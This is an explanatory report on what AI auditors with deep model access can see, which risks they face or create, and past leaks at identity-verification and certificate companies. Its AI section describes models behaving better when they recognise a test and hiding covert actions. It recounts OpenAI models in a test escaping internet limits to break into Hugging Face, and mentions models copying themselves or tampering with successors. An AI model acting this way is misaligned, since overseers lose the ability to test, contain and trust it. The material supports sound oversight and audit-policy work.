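# Risks to and from AI auditors who are given privileged access to models

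## What outside AI auditors see, and why they ask for deep access

An AI auditor is an outside party that checks an AI developer's models or practices and reports on them to the public, a regulator, a customer or the developer's own board. Many auditors call themselves evaluators, assessors or testers. The field is small, and a handful of private organisations do much of the specialised testing. They include METR and Apollo Research, which look for AI systems that might escape human control; SecureBio, which tests for biological risks; and Irregular, which tests for cyber risks. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models before release.

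Auditors are one kind of verifier, meaning anyone who receives sensitive material in order to confirm a claim to others. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, are also verifiers, as are firms that check passports for banks. Verifiers exist because the evidence for a claim is often too sensitive to publish. To show publicly that its training methods do not make models deceptive, for example, a developer would have to reveal those methods to its competitors. Apollo Research has proposed the usual solution, in which an independent party reviews the sensitive internals and reports only its conclusion.

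To do that, an auditor needs privileged access, meaning more than a paying customer gets. Until recently few auditors had much of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) surveyed the field in January 2026 and found that most auditors worked through the same public interface as ordinary users, and that the few with early access rarely got it more than a few weeks before launch. Several of the paper's more than forty authors were employed by auditors.

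### Four kinds of access

Brundage and colleagues sort access into four kinds. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a system and study the outputs. For example, the auditor might ask a model for help with a thousand hacking tasks and count how often it produces working attack code.

Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the system works. The auditor may see the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, some of its internal signals, or its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers). An auditor with the raw chain of thought can find passages where the model writes that its task looks like a test.

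White-box access gives an auditor the model's architecture, its full activations (the internal signals it generates while processing a text) and its weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. An auditor can also build a probe, a small detector that reads the activations, to check whether the model detects that it is being tested even when its written reasoning never mentions a test.

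Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, such as training data, source code, logs and company documents. It also lets auditors fine-tune the model (train it further) and use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual training to refuse dangerous requests. An auditor could use the logs to check whether an alert about a misbehaving AI agent ever reached a person.

White-box access includes grey-box access, which in turn includes black-box access. Outside-the-box access is separate, so an auditor could read board minutes and still have no more access to the model than a customer has. The boundaries are blurry in practice, and Brundage and colleagues themselves class the chain of thought as grey-box in one place and group it with black-box access in another.

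### AI Assurance Levels

How much access an auditor needs depends on how sure the audit's audience wants to be of its findings. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits by how much confidence they can support. They also give cost figures, which are their own loose estimates.

| Level | Length | Main access | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
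| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, its reasoning, some internal information | Any deliberate concealment; abilities that take skill to draw out | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, safety documents, decision records, staff interviews | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine anything | Collusion; tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
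| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for every developer near the frontier, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. They considered METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk to be among the first audits to reach level 1. In January 2026 they judged levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, but thought they could become possible in early and late 2027, respectively, if serious investment began soon.

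An outside auditor at level 1 mostly accepts the company's statements without checking them. At each higher level, auditors rely less on trust and more on direct evidence, so they see more of the company's secrets.

### Why auditors want more than a customer's view

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the early case for deeper access. Apollo Research, one of the organisations that took part, summarised the reasoning in a blog post with the same title (2024): black-box tests show what a model does, while methods that look inside can also show why, and this supports greater confidence in a claim that the model is safe.

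There is also a reasonable case for black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum needed for an audit and lists several advantages: it works on any kind of model, an auditor can repeat the queries at will, and it carries fewer risks than stronger forms of access. The paper also says that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice.

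That last claim is weaker now, because many models can recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model. The researchers edited the model's reasoning and measured how often it then took covert actions, the kind of hidden misbehaviour the test was designed to detect. When they deleted passages noting that the model might be under evaluation, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. So the model behaved better when its reasoning mentioned a test. Auditors using a customer's interface could not have found this out, because it does not allow edits to the reasoning.

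Reading a model's chain of thought is not enough either. Anthropic examined the activations of its model Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases. The model put its awareness into words in another 0.8%. These rates are low and come from the developer's own staff, but an outside auditor with only the chain of thought would have seen roughly one in nine of these cases. Krywko reported a related finding from the research lab Transluce in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (*Scientific American*, September 2026). Models answered somewhat more cautiously when they took the user for an employee of an AI lab. The effects were small on average, and the newer models' reasoning no longer showed that they had recognized such a user.

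Black-box tests can still show that a model has a dangerous ability. If it writes working attack code in a test, it can write attack code, whether or not it recognized the test. A clean result is weaker evidence, because the model may have recognized the test and behaved differently. Apollo Research therefore asks for access to at least raw reasoning, activations, fine-tuning and versions with reduced safeguards. It also wants auditors to have any tool the developer uses to weaken a model's internal representation of being tested.

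Brundage and colleagues report that companies sometimes update a model during an evaluation, or substitute a weaker version when their servers are busy, without telling the auditor. This makes it hard for outside auditors to know which model they tested.

By September 2026 the argument for deep access had shifted from the model to the company developing it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticises the practice of testing only the final checkpoint, the version of a model saved shortly before its public release. Some of the worst dangers may come much earlier, while the company is using the model internally. A misaligned model might set up an unauthorised copy of itself or tamper with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover all the places where its models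 run. The paper's final argument concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

Apollo's example is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. OpenAI models in an internal test got around limits on their internet access and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo argues that a check on the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. That is hard to dispute given the timing, but it is less certain that an auditor working inside OpenAI would have caught it.

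Apollo's remedy is to embed auditors inside the developer, with access like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first two trials. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved or reach the relevant infrastructure data directly. The first trial is decent evidence that insiders find things outsiders cannot. The second suggests that working at the developer's office does not by itself give an auditor deep access.

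Apollo Research has a stake in this argument. It announced in November, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that six of its staff would work within OpenAI for four months. The companies have nonetheless accepted much of the reasoning. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside auditors access comparable to what the company's own risk teams have. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judges that the agreements OpenAI has since signed fall short of it.

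Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as an auditor with none. He said auditors mainly need access to people.

### What an auditor may come to hold

Brundage and colleagues list more than thirty kinds of information that a company might make available to an auditor, from model internals to casual conversations with employees. Only some of these would tempt a thief, a rival or a speculator.

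| What the auditor may hold | Why it helps the audit | What someone else could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, or enough outputs and probabilities to approximate the model | To study the model's workings and confirm which version is in use | Run a copy, or train an imitation |
| Models with safeguards off | To learn the worst case if the safeguards fail | Get help with cyberattacks or weapons |
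| Raw reasoning | To look for deception and evaluation awareness | Train a rival model, or learn how to slip past monitors |
| Training records and internal documents | To check the company's account of what it did | Copy trade secrets, or build a lawsuit |
| Login credentials and company laptops | To work on live systems | Enter the developer's network |
| Unpublished findings | They are the product of the audit | Exploit weaknesses that nobody has fixed |
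| News of launches, delays and incidents | It comes with the work | Trade shares before the market hears |

Few auditors hold all of this at once, and one who examines weights on a locked-down machine in the developer's office risks losing much less material than one who takes files home. Charnock and colleagues count this in favour of embedding auditors, since a company can impose stronger physical controls on its own premises than over a remote connection. They also concede that people who work on site come across secrets that have nothing to do with their audit.

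Auditors also have secrets to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the example of held-out test sets, the questions an auditor keeps private so that no developer can train a model on them. Brundage and colleagues note that companies often decline to promise not to train on an auditor's test material. A leak to the developer can therefore spoil future audits, just as a leak to outsiders can harm the developer. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) likewise say that securing deeper testing means protecting both the evaluators and the developer's model data.

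### Risks for auditors and risks by auditors

Auditors themselves face some of the risks. Attackers may break into their systems, since an auditor can hold a developer's secrets with a fraction of the developer's staff and budget. Outsiders may bribe their employees. Developers may sue them, pressure them to soften a finding, or end their access.

The last two are the hardest to see from outside, because an auditor that fears losing access may soften its findings before anyone asks. Auditors still need the goodwill of the companies they examine to get access, and sometimes to get paid. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for auditors to keep full editorial control and to refuse any payment that depends on what they find. Brundage and colleagues doubt that a rule about payment is enough, since an auditor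 may still suspect that its next contract depends on a favourable report. Friendship can also lead auditors to soften their findings. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that seating auditors among a company's staff was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Other dangers come from the auditors themselves. They may leak confidential material, carelessly or on purpose. They may misuse what they know by trading on it or by passing one client's methods to another, which is a real concern when several rival companies share the same few auditors. They may also run unsafe tests. An auditor who trains a model to bring out its most dangerous skills, or runs an agent without safeguards on a poorly isolated network, can cause the harm the test was meant to measure. Finally, they may certify falsely, even without corruption, because an honest auditor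 at level 1 who relies on a company's word will pass a company that lies.

A single event can be both a risk to auditors and a risk from them, as when someone bribes an auditor to leak information. A rule that only shields auditors from the companies they examine would not prevent this.

Companies that check people's identities are a useful comparison for AI auditors because they also hold sensitive material for many clients in order to vouch for a claim. There are decades of records of their leaks and abuses, while AI auditors have had privileged access for only a few years.

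## Leaks at identity-verification companies

An identity-verification company checks a person's passport, driving licence or face and tells its client whether the person is who they claim to be, or is old enough to use a service. Banks buy these checks to comply with laws against money laundering. Social networks, pornography sites and chat platforms increasingly buy them too, partly because laws such as the UK's Online Safety Act require them to keep children from some material. Users deal with the bank or the platform, and many have never heard of the company that receives their passport photo.

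Criminals can get these photos by bribing staff or posing as clients, but a stolen password, an infected attachment or a badly configured server can be enough.

### AU10TIX

AU10TIX is an Israeli company that checks identity documents, estimates people's ages from photos and tests whether the face in a video belongs to a live person. In June 2024, 404 Media's *ID Verification Service for TikTok, Uber, X Exposed Driver Licenses* revealed that administrative credentials for its systems had been online for more than a year. AU10TIX's website displayed the logos of other companies, including PayPal, Coinbase and LinkedIn, and some of them confirmed that they were current or former clients.

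The credentials belonged to a manager in AU10TIX's network operations centre, according to Dark Reading's *Authenticator for X, TikTok Exposes Personal User Info for 18 Months*. Cyber Security News reported that malware apparently collected them in December 2022 and that someone posted them on a Telegram channel in March 2023. The credentials gave access to a logging platform, which engineers use to record a system's activity and trace faults. The logs contained links to individual users' records, which included names, dates of birth, nationalities, identification numbers and images of identity documents, according to the digital-rights group EFF.

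Mossab Hussein, chief security officer of the firm spiderSilk, found the credentials and reported that they still worked in June 2024, about eighteen months after the theft. He gave 404 Media screenshots and some of the data as proof. There was no sign at the time that anyone else had used the login, and AU10TIX has not published how many people's records could be accessed with it.

AU10TIX's account of the leak has changed. It first said it had "promptly rescinded" the stolen credentials. According to Siegal, when 404 Media told the company about Hussein's finding, AU10TIX conceded that personal data had been "potentially accessible" but said it saw no evidence that anyone had exploited the data. It told the trade publication Digital Transactions that it had removed the credentials from its own systems at once, but had removed them completely only after a researcher pointed out that they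 were still traceable through a monitoring tool.

In a July 2025 statement, AU10TIX described the credentials as inactive and said they could not have reached customer data. It cited an independent forensic review but did not name the reviewer. Its claims are hard to reconcile with what it had said a year earlier, or with the data that Hussein passed to 404 Media. AU10TIX also dated the event to June 2024, when the credentials had already been on Telegram for fifteen months. AU10TIX says it has since shut down the logging tool, tightened its control of employee credentials and expanded its monitoring.

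### Discord and 5CA

Discord, a chat platform, introduced age checks in 2025. A specialist company, k-ID, ran the main checks, and Discord said that k-ID deleted each ID image after checking it. Users who thought the system had got their age wrong could appeal by sending customer support a photo of their ID. Most of the ID images that attackers later stole came from these appeals, according to HotHardware's *Discord Customer Service Data Breach Exposes Scanned IDs And User Data*.

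The support system held the photos alongside names, email addresses, IP addresses, the last four digits of payment cards and users' messages to support staff. The attackers got in around 20 September 2025. They later said they had used the account of a support agent at an outsourcing firm and kept access for 58 hours (TechRadar, *Discord reveals more on data breach*). They wanted a ransom, but Discord said in a statement that it would not pay (PC Gamer, *Discord says 70,000 age-verification ID photos may have been leaked*).

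Discord released the details in stages. On 3 October it told users that the attackers had obtained a "small number" of ID images. On 8 October it put the number at about 70,000 users but did not name the contractor, in a statement reproduced in *Discord Confirms 70,000 Government IDs Exposed in Third-Party Breach* (Dissent, 2025). A day later, it named the contractor as 5CA in *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (Discord, 2025).

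The attackers claimed a much larger leak, with data on 5.5 million users, including 2.1 million photos of IDs. Discord said the numbers in circulation were wrong and part of the extortion attempt. Discord counted affected users while the attackers counted photos, but both figures could be right only if each affected user had sent about thirty photos on average. Neither figure comes from an independent count, and the attackers had a reason to exaggerate the leak while Discord had a reason to play it down.

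The companies also disagree about who was responsible. Discord said this was "not a breach of Discord" but of 5CA. 5CA replied that it "was not hacked", that none of its systems were involved, and that it had not handled any government IDs for Discord. Engadget's *The company Discord blamed for its recent breach says it wasn't hacked* reports that 5CA said the cause may have been "human error" but did not explain whose.

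Some of this may be a matter of wording. If the attackers used a contractor's login to enter a ticketing system that the contractor did not own, 5CA could truthfully say that its own systems were untouched. Discord said it had revoked the contractor's access to "our ticketing system", and press reports identified the software as coming from another supplier, Zendesk. But wording cannot explain why Discord says its vendor used the ID photos to review appeals while 5CA says it handled no IDs. One of them must be wrong, unless they mean different vendors.

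Attackers had also reached Discord's users through a support contractor in an earlier incident. SecurityWeek's *Discord Informs Users of Data Breach Involving Customer Support Provider* reported that someone got into one outside agent's ticket queue, including the attachments. After the 2025 breach, Discord ended its work with the contractor, stopped sending IDs through its general ticketing system, and moved to dedicated age-verification companies. EFF called this an improvement but warned that outsiders still have little means of checking what happens to the data.

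### Persona

Persona verifies identities for OpenAI, Roblox, LinkedIn and others, and in early 2026 it ran a short trial of age checks for some of Discord's UK users. According to *the watchers, pt. 2* (vmfunc, 2026), a small group of security researchers found 2,456 of the company's source code files exposed at a public web address and wrote about them on 16 February. The files were available through source maps, which turn the compressed code a website sends to a browser back into the readable version its engineers wrote.

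A week later, Persona's director of security gave the company's side in *Post-incident review* (Harris, 2026). According to Harris, an engineer set up the site on 4 February to test a new server arrangement and left the source maps on to make debugging easier. Persona had no clear rule against this outside its live systems and no automatic scan to catch it, so the files were public for up to twelve days. Persona took the site down 24 minutes after its security team heard about the researchers' post. Harris says that the site held no customer data and that any visitor's browser already downloads the same code in compressed form.

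The readable code described 269 kinds of check, including comparisons of a user's face with those of politicians, and many readers assumed that everyone who verified their age went through all of them. Persona replied that no client uses the full set, and Malwarebytes later added this correction to *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026). Comments in the code also named individual engineers, and the researchers listed those names in their post. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, told the researchers that some of these people were interns or recent graduates and were now receiving violent threats, and vmfunc took the names down.

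Discord and Persona gave differing accounts of how long Persona kept people's IDs. On a help page that has since been deleted, Discord told UK users in the trial that Persona would store their information for up to seven days. Discord gave the same figure to Gioino (2026), in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*. In its general announcement about age checks, however, Discord had said that its vendors deleted documents "in most cases, immediately after age confirmation", and Song told Gioino that Persona had deleted the trial data immediately after each verification. Song also told vmfunc by email that Persona lets no client keep data for more than three years, that OpenAI's limit is one year, and that for age checks Persona schedules deletion as soon as the check is complete.

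All these statements could be true. Seven days may have been the maximum and immediate deletion the usual practice, and a company can schedule a deletion immediately but carry it out later. Neither users nor the researchers could tell which figure applied to a particular passport, and vmfunc listed the retention periods among the claims that rest on Song's word. Song also said that a sanctions-screening service Persona runs for OpenAI stores nothing, but vmfunc pointed out that outsiders can't distinguish such a service from one that stores everything.

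Persona has since banned public source maps on all its sites and begun blocking them automatically. Discord's trial of Persona is also over. vmfunc wrote that Discord ended it in the week of the post, but both companies told Gioino that it ended before the files came to light. heise's *After user protests* reports that Discord removed the mention of Persona from its support page around 15 February, which fits the companies' account slightly better.

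### Sumsub and two less certain cases

Sumsub, another identity-verification company, took eighteen months to notice an intrusion. In July 2024 an attacker sent its support team a malicious attachment through an outside ticketing platform and gained access to an internal system the team used. Sumsub's *Security Incident Update* (2026) reports that a security review uncovered this only in January 2026. The attacker had accessed names and, for a smaller group, email addresses or phone numbers. Sumsub says no document images, face data or payment details were taken, and describes the number affected only as "a limited number of customer accounts". It says it has since restricted support staff's access and improved its monitoring.

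According to the *Security Notice* from Ndax, a cryptocurrency exchange and Sumsub client, Sumsub detected the incident on 22 January and told its clients on 2 February. Ndax's users heard about the theft more than a year and a half after it happened, shortly after Ndax itself found out.

In a separate incident in March 2025, the researcher Lilith Wittmann got access to user data belonging to Merkur AG, a Sumsub client. Sumsub (2025) denied any breach on its side and blamed an integrator, a firm that connects a client's website to Sumsub's service, for exposing access tokens in verification links. Sumsub's system then released the data because the tokens were genuine. If this account is right, the safety of the data depended partly on a firm that Sumsub had not hired.

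Researchers working with the news site Cybernews said they had found an open database of about one billion sensitive records from at least 26 countries, and linked it to IDMerit, which verifies identities for banks and telecoms companies. IDMerit told Biometric Update (*IDMerit disputes report of 1B records exposed in unsecured ID verification database*) that it does not store such data, that its own systems were never compromised, and that the partners who supply its data had found no breach. It also said that the person who reported the problem had demanded money for a full report. Cybernews acknowledged the request for payment but said that its own team had confirmed the findings. Someone secured the database after the researchers reported it, so a database probably was exposed, but it remains unclear who owned it and whether anyone copied the data.

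The other case became public in September 2026. *Hackers Had A Live Feed Of Every ID This Verification Company Scanned* (Masnick, 2026), an article on the site Techdirt, described 153 million scans of driving licences from an ID-scanning company. For over a year, hackers had apparently received new scans as the company made them. Another 400,000 records appeared on the day the story broke. The total is far larger than the number of documents in the Discord leak, but it counts scans and may include the same licence many times. Techdirt is also a long-standing critic of age verification.

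### Recurring features

Because the facts about IDMerit and the licence scans are less certain, the table leaves them out.

| Feature | AU10TIX | Discord and 5CA | Persona | Sumsub, 2024 | Sumsub and Merkur, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data kept longer than promised | Not reported | Probably kept after use | Statements conflict | Not reported | Not reported |
| Way in through support or appeals | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
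| Further contractor or supplier involved | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, by Sumsub's account |
| Long-lived credentials | Yes | No | No | Not reported | Not reported |
| Problem lasted over a year | Yes | No | No | Yes | Not reported |
| Responsibility in dispute | No, only severity | Yes | No, only severity | No | Sumsub blames the integrator |

In every case in the table, the weak point lay outside the main identity check. It was a logging tool at AU10TIX, a ticket queue at Discord, a test site at Persona, a support system at Sumsub and a client's integration in the Merkur case. Companies often stress that their live verification systems were unaffected, but a leak elsewhere can expose the same data. The AU10TIX logs, for example, led to the same document images that the live system had processed.

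Support channels are a weak point because support staff have to open files from strangers and handle the cases that the automatic process could not settle. At Discord, a user's ID was deleted if the check went smoothly, but a user who appealed left a copy in a support ticket. It is unlikely that 70,000 people had appeals pending at once, so support staff had probably kept many photos after they were no longer needed. Of these cases, Discord's comes closest to showing that a company kept data longer than it had led users to expect. The evidence about Persona consists only of inconsistent statements.

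Only the AU10TIX case clearly shows the danger of long-lived credentials. The company knew about the theft and believed it had cancelled the login, but apparently nobody tested whether the login still worked on every system. A password that expired automatically after a few weeks would still have limited the damage.

Independent researchers found the problems at AU10TIX and Persona and in the Merkur case. Sumsub found its 2024 intrusion itself, but very late. Both AU10TIX and Sumsub cite SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two standard outside assessments of a company's security, as evidence of their safeguards. Neither gives the dates of its assessments, so it is unclear whether assessors had examined the systems that failed.

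Disputes over responsibility arose where several companies had handled the same data. Discord pointed to 5CA, Sumsub to its client's integrator, and IDMerit to its independent data sources. Each company could describe its own systems as secure, and users had no contract with most of the companies that handled their data.

### What case reports cannot show

These cases are only the leaks that somebody discovered and made public, so they overrepresent some kinds of leak and miss others altogether. Extortionists want publicity, and researchers tend to look at companies with famous clients, which makes those leaks more likely to be reported. If a thief copies a database and keeps quiet, the theft doesn't make the news, and a company that finds a small leak early may never need to announce it.

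The cases also cannot establish how often identity-verification companies fail. That would require knowing how many such companies there are, how long each has operated and how many documents each holds. Five leaks would be much more alarming among twenty companies than among several thousand. The cases don't show whether the industry is getting safer either, because the cluster of reports since 2024 may reflect worse security, or just more age checks and more people looking for flaws.

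Support contractors, old passwords left active and poorly maintained test sites recur among the companies that leaked, but companies with no known leak may have them too. Without comparing the two groups, we can't tell how much each feature raises the risk.

The numbers of victims are not comparable, since Discord counted users, its attackers counted photos, Cybernews counted records and Techdirt counted scans. Most of the details come from the companies, which often say they found "no evidence" of misuse. How informative that statement is depends on whether their logs would have recorded misuse. Until January 2026, Sumsub could presumably have said the same about its 2024 intrusion, based on its logs.

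## Bribed staff, sham customers and false certificates in identity checking

Verifiers can lose records even while their systems work as designed, because the person requesting them has a valid login or a paid account. They can also do harm without losing any records, by vouching for something false.

### Bribed staff at Coinbase

On 15 May 2025 Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed that criminals had paid customer support agents outside the US to copy customer records. The agents took names, addresses, account data and images of government IDs, according to Insurance Journal's *Coinbase Says Bribed Workers Leaked Data to Hacker Seeking $20 Million* (2025). The criminals planned to pose as Coinbase and talk customers into handing over their cryptocurrency.

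The bribed agents worked for overseas contractors. SecurityInfoWatch's *Coinbase Reveals Insider Bribery Scheme Led to Data Breach, Potential $400M Cost* (2025) reports that the attackers used contact-centre logins obtained through the bribes. Much of the theft would have looked like ordinary work in Coinbase's systems, because support agents need to open customers' records to do their jobs.

Coinbase had caught some agents "accessing data without business need" in previous months and fired them, according to a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission quoted in Value the Markets' *Coinbase said cyber crooks stole customer information and demanded $20 million ransom*. But its executives learned of the wider attack only on 11 May, when the attackers contacted the company, according to Security Boulevard's *Coinbase Says Breach May Cost $400 Million, Issues $20 Million Bounty* (2025).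 Coinbase had apparently treated the agents as separate cases of misconduct and had not realised that one group was paying them.

The attackers wanted $20 million to keep quiet. Coinbase refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the attackers' arrest and conviction. Fortune (2025) reported that Coinbase estimated the incident would cost between $180 million and $400 million, including repayments to customers who had fallen for the scams.

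The theft affected fewer than 1% of the customers who trade on Coinbase each month. Weiss and Roberts (2025) put the number in the "tens of thousands" and called it the biggest security incident in the company's history. If the number is below 100,000, even Coinbase's low estimate of the cost comes to more than $1,800 per affected customer. A few dishonest contractors can therefore cost a company far more than they could repay.

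### Sham customers at ChoicePoint and Court Ventures

Criminals can get personal data without bribing staff if a company sells it to them directly. *ChoicePoints Data Breach Fine Sets Record* (Carlson, 2006) calls the data broker ChoicePoint an ID-verification vendor. ChoicePoint sold personal information to more than 50,000 businesses, and its records included Social Security numbers, dates of birth and credit histories. In October 2004 it discovered that some of its customers were identity thieves posing as legitimate companies.

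ChoicePoint told its clients and the public that every customer had to pass "a rigorous credentialing process". The FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, alleged that ChoicePoint had approved people who lied about their credentials and gave commercial mail drops as their business addresses. Some applicants reportedly used fax machines in public shops to apply for several supposedly separate companies. ChoicePoint received subpoenas about fraud going back to 2001, but the FTC said it did not tighten its approval process or start monitoring its customers.

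ABC News' *ChoicePoint Fraud Illustrates Identity Threat* reports that the company first sent about 35,000 warning letters and later another 110,000. The regulator finally counted more than 163,000 people affected and at least 800 cases of identity theft. In January 2006, without admitting that it had broken the law, ChoicePoint agreed to pay a $10 million civil penalty, then the largest in the regulator's history, and $5 million to compensate consumers.

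The settlement required ChoicePoint to verify the identity of businesses that applied for consumer reports, visit some of their premises and audit how customers used the data. It also required an outside professional to assess the company's security every two years until 2026. ChoicePoint had another breach despite these measures, and the FTC later obtained a modified court order requiring the company to report every two months, for two years, on how it was protecting the breached database.

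Court Ventures, a Californian company, made a similar mistake with one customer, Hieu Minh Ngo, who lived in Vietnam and persuaded it that he was a private investigator. He actually ran websites where criminals could look up Americans' Social Security numbers, dates of birth and addresses. Court Ventures had a data-sharing contract with another company, US Info Search, and gave Ngo access to that company's records. US Info Search's chief executive said the records were meant for verifying identities and preventing fraud.

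When the credit bureau Experian bought Court Ventures in March 2012, it acquired Ngo as a customer. Sales to him continued for almost ten more months, according to the security journalist Brian Krebs (2014). US Info Search's chief executive told Krebs that Ngo had paid with large wire transfers from Singapore. Experian said in a statement carried by The Register (2013) that it learned of the problem from the US Secret Service. Tony Hadley, a senior Experian executive, told a Senate committee that before the purchase "we didn't have total access to all the information we needed" to vet the business fully.

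Experian has said that nobody accessed its own databases and that Court Ventures had been selling to Ngo for over a year before Experian took it over. Both points are accurate, but they do not explain why Experian failed to review him as a customer in the months after the takeover. Experian later sued Court Ventures' former owners.

Ngo could search the records of roughly 200 million people, a figure that reports of this case often give as the number of victims. He had to pay for the searches he ran. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Vietnamese National Sentenced to 13 Years in Prison*, more than 1,300 customers made over three million queries on his sites. The number of people exposed could be higher than the number of queries. When Krebs searched for his own name, he got several pages of at least ten records each, and could click a link to see the sensitive details in any of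 them.

Hadley also told the senators there had been "no allegation that any harm has come" from the scam. By the time a judge sentenced Ngo, the US tax authority had confirmed that criminals had filed $65 million in fraudulent tax returns in the names of 13,673 people whose details his sites had sold. Some of those details may have come from elsewhere, because Ngo also admitted stealing data from a New Jersey business.

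ChoicePoint approved applications that themselves contained evidence of fraud. Court Ventures believed a customer's false story about his profession, and Experian took over its customer list without checking it properly. In both cases the seller also paid too little attention to what customers did after approval. A lone investigator looking up enough people to supply a criminal marketplace should have raised suspicion, however convincing his application was.

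### What a certificate authority does

A certificate authority verifies websites instead of people. When someone visits their bank's website, their browser needs to know that it has reached the bank and not an impostor who is intercepting the connection. The authority vouches for this in advance:

1. The website's owner creates a pair of linked numbers called keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who asks.
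2. The owner sends the public key and the website's name to a certificate authority.
3. The authority checks that the applicant controls the name, for example by writing to the email address in its registration record.
4. The authority issues a certificate, a small file that links the name to the public key, and signs it with the authority's own private key.
5. When a visitor arrives, the browser checks that an authority it trusts signed the certificate and that the website holds the matching private key. It then sets up an encrypted connection.

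Browsers come with a list of trusted authorities. To get onto the list and stay there, an authority must convince browser makers such as Google and Mozilla that it follows the industry's rules, the Baseline Requirements. The evidence is largely regular audits by accounting firms.

Normally, any authority on the list can issue a certificate for any website, so a bank that chooses its authority carefully is still exposed to mistakes by all the others. In 2011 there were hundreds of these companies worldwide, with limited supervision, according to the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom (2011). An attacker who has a false certificate and can redirect people's traffic can pose as a website without triggering the browser's usual warning.

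### False certificates from DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that began as a venture among notaries and also issued certificates for government services. In the summer of 2011 an intruder used its systems to issue false certificates for Google, Skype, Facebook, the CIA and many others. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) is the final account of the investigation by the Dutch security company Fox-IT.

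The intruder got into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June. The servers that issued certificates had no direct connection to the internet, but the intruder reached them on 1 July through other machines on the company's network. After several failed attempts, the intruder issued the first false certificate on 10 July.

DigiNotar's defences were poor. Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), describes outdated software on the web servers and no antivirus protection on the machines examined. The certificate servers were in a physically secure room, but an intruder could access all of them over the network with one username and a weak password.

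DigiNotar's staff discovered the false certificates on 19 July, after repairing an automatic test that had stopped working. They revoked more than 300 over the following days and believed they had dealt with the problem. But they missed one that covered all of Google's sites, because it was not in the company's records. Browsers can check with an authority whether a certificate is still valid, and DigiNotar's server was set up to reply "good" for certificates it had no record of.

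From 4 August someone used this certificate to intercept traffic between Google and people in Iran. On 28 August an Iranian Gmail user posted a warning that the Chrome browser had shown him. Chrome had detected the certificate only because Google had built in an extra check for its own websites. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day. By then, requests to check it had come from 298,140 internet addresses, about 95% of them in Iran. This is only a rough guide to the number of victims, since people can share an address or use several.

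Fox-IT eventually identified 531 false certificates but could not establish that the list was complete. DigiNotar kept its activity logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with some of the logs. As a result, nobody could be sure which of the company's certificates were genuine.

DigiNotar had not promptly told its customers or the authorities about the attack. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists this failure among the main problems. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, and most of the browser makers that still trusted the company then did the same. A court declared it bankrupt on 20 September. Its parent, VASCO, had bought it that January for $12.9 million, according to the Daily Herald's *VASC0 subsidiary in Netherlands declared bankrupt*.

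DigiNotar had also undergone audits. When the Dutch telecoms regulator OPTA cancelled DigiNotar's registration, the bankruptcy trustee objected that the auditors had never criticised the decision to put all the certificate servers in one network domain. OPTA rejected this argument in its ruling on the objection, *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar* (2012), reasoning that an auditor's failure to criticise a security measure does not show that the measure is adequate.

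### Symantec and its auditors

Symantec, one of the world's largest sellers of certificates, lost browsers' trust without a comparable break-in. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* lists its failures, including many test certificates that staff issued between 2009 and 2015 for names Symantec did not control. Some of those names belonged to Google and the browser maker Opera. Symantec fired three employees and had to revise its "final report" repeatedly as more cases emerged.

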